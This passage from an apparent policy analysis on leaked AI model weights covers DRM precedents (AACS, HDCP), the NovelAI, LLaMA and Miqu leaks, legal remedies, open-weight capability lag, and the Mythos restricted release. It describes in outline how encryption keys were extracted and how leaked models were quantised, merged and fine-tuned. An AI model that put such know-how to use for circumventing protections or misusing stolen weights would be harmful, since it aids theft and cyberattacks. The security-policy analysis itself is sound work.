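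In another respect, the model understated the protection, because it treated a cracked disc as having none left. Another of Felten's readers pointed out that studios still encrypted ordinary DVDs years after hackers had completely broken the system, so they presumably thought even weak protection was worth having. Copying was a nuisance, and high-definition films made very large files. Someone with only a title key still needed the disc.

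There is therefore little evidence that revocation saved most of the value of AACS. Studios still kept selling Blu-ray discs for many years, which suggests that their revenue depended less on unbroken encryption than either side had assumed.

### AACS 2

For Ultra HD Blu-ray, released around 2015, AACS LA introduced a second version of AACS and stopped publishing the design. Batori described the new conditions in *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at the same hackers' congress. Companies had to sign strict confidentiality agreements to see the specification. To play a disc on a PC, a customer needed Windows 10, the program PowerDVD, and an Intel processor with SGX, a feature that runs code in a sealed area that the rest of the computer is not supposed to be able to read.

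TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes* reported that full copies of Ultra HD discs and dozens of AACS 2 keys had appeared online by the end of 2017. A new test version of the copying program AnyDVD used those keys, while makers of disc drives closed security holes. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported that another copying program, DeUHD, defeated the revised AACS 2.1 system in 2018, and that copies of the film *Fury* were online within hours of the program's release.

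In 2022 researchers got the keys out of PowerDVD itself. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, from sgx.fail, describes how they ran the program on an older computer with a known flaw in SGX and extracted the secret that the machine used to prove it was genuine. They could then run PowerDVD's sealed code outside SGX. The server that issues AACS 2 keys could not distinguish this from a genuine SGX machine and sent them a set.

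Intel had published a fix for this kind of flaw, but users got it through updates to the computer's basic firmware, which are awkward to install. PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, chose to let the program run on machines without the fix. Refusing would have turned away many of its customers. AACS LA had faced much the same choice in 2007, when it could not revoke the hacked software players until their users had updated.

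Batori's talk gave the first public description of how AACS 2 works and the first public demonstration of a full break, including playback of an Ultra HD disc on an unofficial system. By then, Intel had dropped SGX from its Core processors, starting with the 11th generation, so PCs with those chips could not officially play the discs.

### Satellite television and HDCP

Metzger (2007) writes in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?* that schemes like AACS had worked well for satellite television. A satellite company has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can send them replacement hardware, such as a smart card. It also has no stock that a key change could ruin, only a signal on its way to the customer. Viewers with pirate decoders need a constant supply of fresh keys and cannot go back for programmes they missed when a key stopped working, so keys that leak slowly are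 of little use to them.

Disc makers have none of these advantages. They can't be sure of reaching the owner of a player, and anyone with an old key can still decrypt the discs already sold.

A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can cut a customer off, much as the satellite company can. But it cannot stop somebody who holds the weights from running the model, just as a satellite company cannot stop a viewer from watching a programme they have already recorded.

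The other comparison is with a leak that revocation could not repair at all. Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video as it travels along the cable from a player to a screen. Each device has forty secret keys and a public identifier of twenty ones and twenty zeros. When two devices connect, each uses the other's identifier to choose which of its own keys to add up. The two totals match because every device's secret keys come from a single master key, a 40-by-40 table of numbers.

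In September 2010 somebody published the HDCP master key, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. HDCP's revocation list blocked compromised devices by their identifiers, but anyone with the master key could invent a new identifier and calculate valid secret keys for it. Blocking all of the about 138 billion possible identifiers would have blocked every legitimate screen as well.

Revocation works in AACS because a leaked player key gives access to only one position in the system, and the central secrets are still safe. The CCC slides listed a leak of AACS LA's own secrets among the few things that could break AACS forever, but described it as unlikely. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be an intruder with lasting access to its systems who could copy each new model when it was finished.

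### How far the comparison with weights goes

A leaked model resembles a leaked disc key in that old releases stay open for good and new ones have to be broken separately. The developer has an advantage over the studios, though, because a leaked snapshot gives no access to later models. Arnezami's key went on opening new discs until AACS LA had updated the players and the studios had pressed discs with a new block. The developer doesn't have to identify a leaked key or give notice, and honest customers lose nothing.

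But leaked weights are the product itself and work without any further release. A disc key contains no film, so its holder needed a copy of each disc, and the key gained value only as long as the industry kept making discs it could open. Leaked weights are more like a movie that somebody has already decrypted and uploaded, and revocation did nothing about those. Even that comparison understates what the thief has, because the holder of a model can modify it and may improve it, while a copied film stays the same.

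Felten's formula also assumes that protection becomes less valuable with time after each release. That is plausible for a studio's revenue and perhaps for an AI developer's, and the same ratio could be calculated for models. Metzger doubted the assumption even for films. Studios wanted to charge different prices in different countries, keep films off the internet, and sell people the same titles again in a later format. A leak of discs that were several months old would defeat these aims about as well as a leak of new ones.

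The misuse that worries Nevo does not fade with time either, and AACS never had to deal with that kind of harm. The studios were protecting income, and if they lost a few months of it on one film, they could hope to earn more on the next. So the AACS precedent can help estimate a developer's revenue and, to some extent, its lead, but it offers no evidence about control over misuse.

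## What happened to developers whose weights leaked

Unlike the film studios, AI developers have had few public leaks to learn from. RAND counts one leaked leading model, arguably two, based on news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's "Miqu" in 2024. An earlier leak exposed the model that NovelAI, a small company, was selling access to. All three leaks are known because someone posted the files publicly. A thief who kept a stolen model private would leave no such record, so these cases are weak evidence about espionage.

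### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and, since 3 October 2022, for making anime-style pictures. It built its first image model by fine-tuning Stability AI's open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, on tagged drawings from a fan site.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion itself had reportedly leaked on the forum 4chan before its release in August 2022, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. Stability AI published the weights within days, so the leak can only have made such misuse start sooner.

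NovelAI had no plans to release its model. Three days after its image tool went on sale, an intruder broke into the company's private code repositories. NovelAI announced the breach and said proprietary software and source code had leaked. The weights and code were soon circulating as a torrent, a download that users' computers pass directly to one another without a central host.

The people who downloaded it had little left to work out. The model shared Stable Diffusion's architecture, so free software that already ran Stable Diffusion could run NovelAI's version with small changes, on the graphics card of a gaming PC. Hobbyists then began to merge it with other models. In the simplest kind of merge, a program takes each weight in model A and the matching weight in model B and averages them:

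*w*(new) = *α* *w*(A) + (1 − *α*) *w*(B)

Here *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of each model goes into the mixture. Merging works when both models were trained from the same base model, as NovelAI's and most hobbyist models were. The merged file matches neither original, and after a few rounds of merging it is hard to show where any part came from. Many of the free anime models that followed, including the very popular Anything V3, are widely believed to derive from the leak.

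NovelAI released its second image model a year later, in October 2023, and a third that November. It built the third on Stable Diffusion XL, a newer and larger base with a different architecture, so nobody could recreate it by merging or patching the leaked file. The stolen code stayed useful for longer than the weights did. The third model could not draw comic panels, and *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user guide, explains this by citing the 2022 code, which showed that NovelAI had filtered comics out of its training images.

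Of the three cases, this one is the most informative about revenue. For a year, anyone with a suitable computer could run NovelAI's newest image model for free, yet the company stayed in business and paid for successors. But its subscriptions also covered the writing tools, and subscribers did not need a graphics card or have to deal with hobbyist software. NovelAI's sales figures are private, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers it lost because of the leak.

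### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in late February 2023. The models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta's research paper reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that barred commercial use.

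That arrangement lasted about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the torrent on 4chan to 3 March. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's download instructions on GitHub, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it defended its release strategy. It also sent takedown notices, one of which led GitHub to remove llama-dl, a script that downloaded the files. But other users had converted the weights to a more convenient format and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where at least one copy stayed up long enough for academic researchers to build their published code around it.

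In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called Meta's vetting and safeguards minimal and complained that the full model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They also objected that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. LLaMA was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests, so there were no trained refusals for anyone to remove.

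Outsiders first made the model easier to run. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. The program relied on quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. It divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale *s*, and replaces every weight *w* in the block with a small whole number *q* such that

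*w* ≈ *s* × *q*

The smallest LLaMA needs about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs roughly 4 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, and its answers are only a little worse. Within days people had it running, very slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card. Gerganov's program didn't include the weights, so users had to find them themselves, and the torrent was the easiest place to look.

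Meanwhile, on 13 March, a Stanford team presented Alpaca, a chatbot it had made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 example answers. Training took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours, and cost less than $100. Meta reported using about 82,000 chip-hours to pre-train the same LLaMA model, some 3,400 times as many. In a small blind comparison, the team's own members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Stanford took its public demonstration offline within days, citing hosting costs and Alpaca's tendency to produce false statements.

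Vicuna followed at the end of March. A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's answers scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT's. The group described this test as non-scientific.

University researchers could get LLaMA by applying for it, and the Alpaca and Vicuna teams both tried to respect Meta's licence, though people often cite their models as products of the leak. The Vicuna team at first published only the difference between its weights and Meta's. Anyone who wanted to run Vicuna had to add that difference to the original LLaMA weights, which in theory required Meta's approval. In practice, everybody else could get the original weights from the torrent. The leak let thousands of people without a university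 post run these models and make more of them.

Companies were more careful, because a firm that built a product on leaked LLaMA weights would have been publicly breaking Meta's terms. Several groups therefore trained replacements from scratch. The start-up MosaicML released one, MPT-7B, in May 2023 and allowed commercial use. It reported that the model matched the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had cost about $200,000 to train. Meta's licence had kept businesses from using its weights for about two months before they had a lawful substitute for the smallest version.

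In an internal memo that leaked that same month, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the one clear winner, because outsiders were working for free on Meta's architecture and the company could build their improvements into its own products.

Meta released Llama 2's weights to almost everyone in July 2023 and allowed commercial use, except by companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users. The release was probably not simply a reaction to the leak. According to Meta's documentation, Llama 2's training began in January, two months before the torrent, and Meta had already published the weights of most of its OPT language models in 2022. When it announced Llama 2, Meta cited demand, saying it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version. The leak may have made the open licence an easier decision, but nothing Meta has published shows that it did.

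Meta also had little revenue to lose. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not the company's business model. Outsiders' work on LLaMA was therefore almost entirely a gain for Meta, though it would have been much less welcome to a company that depended on revenue from its model.

### Miqu, January 2024

The French company Mistral sold access to its models, though it gave some away. Around 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users noticed the model expected prompts in Mistral's format and guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

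The Decoder reported that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests and beat the paid Mistral Medium in some. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. Hobbyists ran the tests in the first few days, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that the leaked model was close to the best one Mistral was selling.

Three days later, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model for a few customers by retraining Meta's Llama 2. ItQfinished the pre-training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first open-weight model, in September 2023. Mensch wrote that the company had made good progress since and told readers to "stay tuned".

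Mensch also commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that they remove the files. In a discussion on the same site titled *Ethical issue(s)*, users argued over whether to report the upload. One advised asking Mistral before anybody took it down, since the company seemed not to care.

Mistral could have traced the file to its source if it had hidden a different watermark in each customer's copy, but Mensch did not say whether the company identified the source that way.

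The leaked files stored each weight in about five bits or fewer, which reduced the model from about 140 gigabytes to less than 50. This made it easier to run, but standard fine-tuning tools were built for 16-bit weights. Another user soon converted the weights back to 16 bits, which gave hobbyists a version they could train, although it could not restore the precision lost in quantisation.

They used Miqu to make many other models. Senku-70B was a fine-tuned Miqu, and Midnight Miqu was a merge that became popular for writing fiction. The makers of Miquliz-120B interleaved layers from Miqu with layers from another model of the same shape to produce a larger network without new training. VentureBeat quoted Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning researcher at JPMorgan Chase, who thought that fine-tuned versions might outperform GPT-4 "pretty soon". The makers of these models published good scores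 on particular tests, but none of the models became known for matching GPT-4 overall.

Mistral launched its next flagship, Mistral Large, on 26 February, four weeks after the leak. It kept that model's weights closed and sold access through its own service and Microsoft's. It continued to publish the weights of other models. In June investors valued the company at nearly €6 billion, about three times its valuation the previous December.

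Mensch's relaxed reply is easier to understand because the leaked model had about a month left near the top of Mistral's range before Mistral Large was released. Staying relaxed would have been harder if Mistral Large itself had leaked on launch day.

### What three leaks can and cannot settle

Meta, NovelAI and Mistral all survived their leaks and later released better models, which fits the view that a company can outlast the loss of one model's weights. It doesn't show that the leaks were harmless, because nobody can observe how the companies would have done without them. Spending on generative AI grew so fast in 2023 and 2024 that a developer could have lost a good deal of business to a leak and still have grown.

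Two of the companies also gave weights away, which makes the comparison less clear. Meta made Llama 2 free to download legally in July 2023, so the leaked LLaMA lost most of its users to its successor. A closed developer that wants to charge for its next model cannot count on users switching in the same way.

There is even less evidence about how the leaks affected the developers' lead over rivals. Hobbyists and academics took up these models most eagerly. No competing laboratory is known to have used leaked weights to catch up, but one that did would have had good reason to hide it.

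These cases are a poor guide to how people might misuse a leaked 2026 model, because the leaked models were far weaker. Nobody is known to have used any of these models in a mass-casualty attack, but Nevo warned about models that can already help with such an attack.

### What the law leaves a developer

Trade secret law is the most natural legal protection for closed weights. In the United States, it covers information that is valuable because others do not have it, as long as the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A 2016 European Union directive sets a similar test. The owner can sue the person who took the secret and anyone who uses it knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. Courts can award damages and order a defendant to stop.

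Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. That case did not involve model weights, but it shows that prosecutors can prosecute an insider they can identify and arrest.

Trade secret protection weakens once the information is widely published. In California, the owners of the old DVD encryption won an order against Andrew Bunner, who had posted a program that decrypted DVDs. An appeals court overturned the order in 2004 because so many people had already republished the program that the information had probably stopped being secret by the time Bunner posted it. After such a leak, the original thief can still owe damages, but it is much harder to stop the thousands of people who download the file later.

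NovelAI had the clearest trade secret case of the three developers, since an intruder had broken into its private repositories. Meta would have had to argue that a file it was sending to outside researchers was still a secret. Mensch's statement that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly" would have made secrecy harder to argue in court. None of the three is publicly known to have won a judgment against anyone over its leak.

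Copyright would be more useful against people who copy a file that is already public, because it protects works that are not secret. But whether weights qualify is uncertain. American copyright protects human creativity, not effort or expense, as the US Supreme Court held in 1991 in a case about telephone directories. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, but software calculates every number in the file. A developer could argue that ordinary programs are protected even though a compiler produces their final form. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, and no human-written version of the weights exists.

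American courts have refused copyright to a picture whose applicant named a machine as its only author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The case leaves open how much human choice a set of weights would need to qualify for copyright. Courts elsewhere have begun to rule on whether weights contain other people's works. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the pictures it had trained on, while a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. Neither decision settled what rights a developer has in its own weights.

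A developer can send takedown notices without settling any of this. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can tell a website that a file infringes its rights, and the website keeps its legal immunity if it removes the file promptly. The person who posted the file can object, and the site may then restore it after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues. Most people don't object, so a notice usually works even when the claim is doubtful. But it works only on a host that is subject to the law, and a torrent has no host, so Meta's notices made LLaMA harder to find but never made it unavailable.

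Contracts bind only the people who agreed to them. Meta could have sued an approved researcher who passed on the weights, if it had been able to prove who did it, and Mistral could have pursued its customer, but a stranger who found the files on 4chan had not agreed to any contract. Even so, LLaMA's licence had more practical effect than Meta's takedown notices. It led the Vicuna group to hold back its full weights and companies to look for other models, because both had reputations and assets to protect.

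The law is most useful for protecting revenue, because a company that sells a product built on stolen weights is easy to sue. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter an anonymous hobbyist, and even less to deter a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

### No confirmed frontier leak in 2025 or 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed that the weights of a closed frontier model leaked in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic had two well-publicised leaks of other kinds. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March. The following month, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, but they had access only to the running model and not to its weights.

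The Mythos episode and the Miqu leak both began outside the company that developed the model. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people across the 40 or so companies with access to Mythos could probably use it. He thought a leak "was bound to happen". Somebody could still cut off access to the machines on which Anthropic's partners used Mythos, but Mistral's customer had a copy of the weights, so a single employee could leak them.

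The closest thing to a weight leak in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders broke in twice in October, the first time with stolen internal credentials. The second time, they reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company's admission that a limited set of accounts had lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

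The attackers seem to have taken the models incidentally. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders were a criminal gang looking for access tokens, which they could resell to people who wanted to use AI models at somebody else's expense. It also lists unfinished model weights among the losses of a few customers. Fireworks has not named those customers or described the models, and nothing suggests that any of the models was at the frontier. A break-in at Fireworks, their supplier, exposed these customers' weights, and in the second breach the weak point was one of Fireworks' own suppliers.

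A future leak may also be hard to recognise, because a weight file comes with no proof of where it was made. Even the size displayed for a model can be wrong. One Hugging Face user uploaded *leviathan-19t*, which the site displays as a model with 19 trillion weights, although it is empty. The site multiplies the dimensions listed in each file and adds up the results, without reading the data. The uploader listed 4,422 tables of 65,536 by 65,536 numbers, which account for almost all of the 19 trillion.

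Testing a file's behaviour is more informative, but someone has to get the model running, and a good result shows only that the model is capable. Miqu's users had the prompt format and the test scores but could not tell whether the model was Mistral's or an imitation until Mensch told them. A developer that had lost a more valuable model might not confirm the leak as quickly.

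## How quickly a leaked model loses its value

A leaked model gives its holder an advantage only until an equally good model is available some other way. The easiest alternative is to download an open-weight model, which is free and usually legal. The capability lag, meaning the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, is therefore a rough measure of how long a leak matters to anyone who just wants the best model they can get.

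A stolen model's value also depends on its age when the thief copies it. Suppose freely downloadable models always catch up with a closed model four months after its release. A thief who copies the closed model on release day is four months ahead of the public, but one who copies it three months later is only one month ahead. After five months, the copy is no more valuable than a free download. Because the four-month lag starts at release, a thief who copies the model three months before launch would be seven months ahead.

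### Measurements of the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag between the best open-weight model and the leading model at four months. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score based on results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date, and the four-month figure is the average over all the days.

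The scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is lenient, and when they required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag was six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By score alone, closed models had passed its level at least five months earlier. But its score's uncertainty range ran from about 148 to 159, so under the lenient rule it could count as matching a newer model.

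The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points.

Epoch's estimate of the lag is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on a version of the index that covers only cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

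The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, which AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into fully, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025.

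CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 offensive hacking tasks to estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures hold, open-weight models trail by about one doubling, so they can complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

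The longest estimate comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. Private benchmarks have secret questions, so developers cannot train on them. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. From about 110 comparisons, they estimate that the current lag is four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

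### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch's overall figure rises from four months to six under a stricter rule on the same data. Averaging also matters, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on an index that combines many skills while trailing badly on some kinds of work.

The split between public and private benchmarks probably arises because public questions can end up in the training data, or because a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on them improves. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and gives this as one reason its estimate may be too short.

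Two problems could make the private figure overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data, and those hosts sometimes have faults that lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped closed models reach the benchmark's thresholds early. Even so, someone who steals a model will mostly use it on unpublished problems, so for general work the lag is probably closer to eight to ten months than to four.

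The studies differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Epoch's overall figure rose from three months to four, but the change is small and Epoch used different periods.

This matters because all these studies measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match. The holder of a leaked model would rather know how long a free model will take to match today's best closed one, and nobody can measure that until it happens. If the lag is growing, the published figures understate it for a model stolen now.

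The lag estimates are also too short because they leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones. A thief who gets into a developer's systems might find a model that no outsider has tested. Its advantage would be the normal lag plus however long the developer held the model back. That delay varies and is often secret, so nobody can add a standard number of months to the estimates.

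### Felten's formula applied to models

The formula that Felten published on Princeton CITP's blog for leaked disc keys, *C*/(*C* + *L*), can also roughly estimate the share of protected value a developer keeps. Protected value is the part of the developer's revenue that depends on keeping the weights secret. For model weights, *C* becomes the average time between leaks, and *L* is still the time over which a release earns most of its protected value.

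For illustration, let *L* be four months, Epoch's overall lag, because the developer no longer earns much from secrecy once customers can download an equivalent for free. The second column of results uses nine months, the middle of the range for private benchmarks.

| Average time between leaks | Share kept if *L* is 4 months | Share kept if *L* is 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 86% | 73% |
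| 12 months | 75% | 57% |
| 4 months | 50% | 31% |
| 1 month | 20% | 10% |

A developer with a leak every two years therefore keeps most of its protected value with either figure, while one with a leak every month keeps very little. Nobody knows *C* for frontier developers. None has confirmed a leak of its weights in 2025 or 2026, which could mean that leaks are rare or that victims don't notice or report them.

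The right value of *C* may also depend on other companies. If a rival's equally good model leaks to the public, customers willing to use stolen weights have an alternative to both products. Suppose five frontier developers each have a leak every 24 months on average, at random times. Then a leak happens somewhere every 4.8 months on average, and with *L* at four months, each developer keeps about 55% of its protected value instead of 86%.

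Felten's model has the protected value declining smoothly after release. A closed model's value might instead hold up until a free equivalent arrives and then drop to nothing. In that case the share kept is

(*C*/*L*) × (1 − e^(−*L*/*C*))

If *L* is four months, this comes to 92% for a leak every two years, 63% for one every four months and 25% for one every month. How often leaks happen matters more than the shape of the decline.

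The formula also assumes that a leak destroys all the remaining protected value of every model released so far. That is too pessimistic for AI developers, because many customers would not use stolen weights or could not run them. If a leak destroys only a share *s* of the remaining value, the developer keeps a fraction 1 − *s* × *L*/(*C* + *L*) of its protected value. If *s* is 20%, an invented figure, a developer with a leak every four months keeps 90% rather than half.

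Felten also assumed that the attacker wants to hurt the studios as much as possible and publishes what it breaks. A spy agency that steals weights would want to keep them private. The developer's sales might not fall, but the agency could use the model for as long as it likes. Leaks also don't necessarily happen at random. An intruder who stays in a developer's network could copy several models in a row, and a company that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security.

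The formula also counts only the developer's losses. If someone uses a leaked model to shut down a hospital's computers, *C*/(*C* + *L*) does not include the harm to the hospital and its patients. A developer could keep 86% of its protected value in a year even if its leaked model did enormous damage to other people that year.

### What a model is worth to an attacker

The lag and the formula both measure a model's value relative to the alternatives, but Nevo argued that its value to an attacker depends on whether it can do a particular job. Criminals may not need the best model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that no single difficult task holds back cybercrime as a whole, but that a capable model running privately could help with many such tasks. He described criminals managing teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with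 only occasional supervision. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models when it came out, but Saxe considered it good enough for this.

The capability lag still limits how long a leak adds to the danger of misuse, because attackers no longer need the stolen model once a free one has the same ability. But the danger continues, because everyone then has an ability that previously only the thief and the developer had. An attacker's copy loses its value when the attack stops working, which happens only if defenders fix the flaws the attack exploits, screen the orders it depends on or prepare treatments for the harm it causes.

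### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time defenders have to do this an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee what a new generation of models will let bad actors do, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely, partly by locking down their weights. She accepts that AI could make terrible attacks much easier and that people will attempt them, but she objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. Building the most advanced model always takes a huge computing cluster, so governments can track who is able to do it. But an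 ability that needs such a cluster today may run on an expensive gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

She therefore recommends using the delay rather than trying to make it permanent. For hacking, that could mean helping power and water companies improve their security and building the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for this kind of work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. It reduces the harm an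 ability causes at a given level of spread, instead of trying to stop the spread.

Toner argues that companies and governments can lengthen the buffer either by delaying the spread of an ability or by foreseeing it earlier. She thinks it is valuable that developers keep their newest models private and that free equivalents arrive only months or years later.

A leak shortens that delay. If the delay would have lasted five months and the weights appear on a public website after two, defenders lose the other three. If a single group steals the weights and doesn't share them, the delay ends early only for that group's targets, but they probably don't know it and may plan as though they still had time. A leak does less damage if the developer notices and announces it, because defenders then know to hurry.

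Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive together, or someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some defences may also take too long to build. AISI, too, describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and measures it at four to seven months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

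The clearest attempt to use such a buffer was the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic ran the release through Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used the model to look for flaws in important software.

Anthropic and its partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Techzine reported that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. The Hacker News (2026) reported 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often the work of a few volunteers.

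Somebody has to confirm a flaw, report it and write a patch before the flaw is harmless. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that by the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and could confirm patches for only 97, about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

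In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, restricting Mythos delayed attackers less than Anthropic hoped, since they could have looked for many of the same flaws with models they already had. But building exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in, is a separate skill, and Anthropic based its case for the restriction largely on Mythos's ability to do that.

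The buffer for that skill lasted a little under five months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on a benchmark for finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

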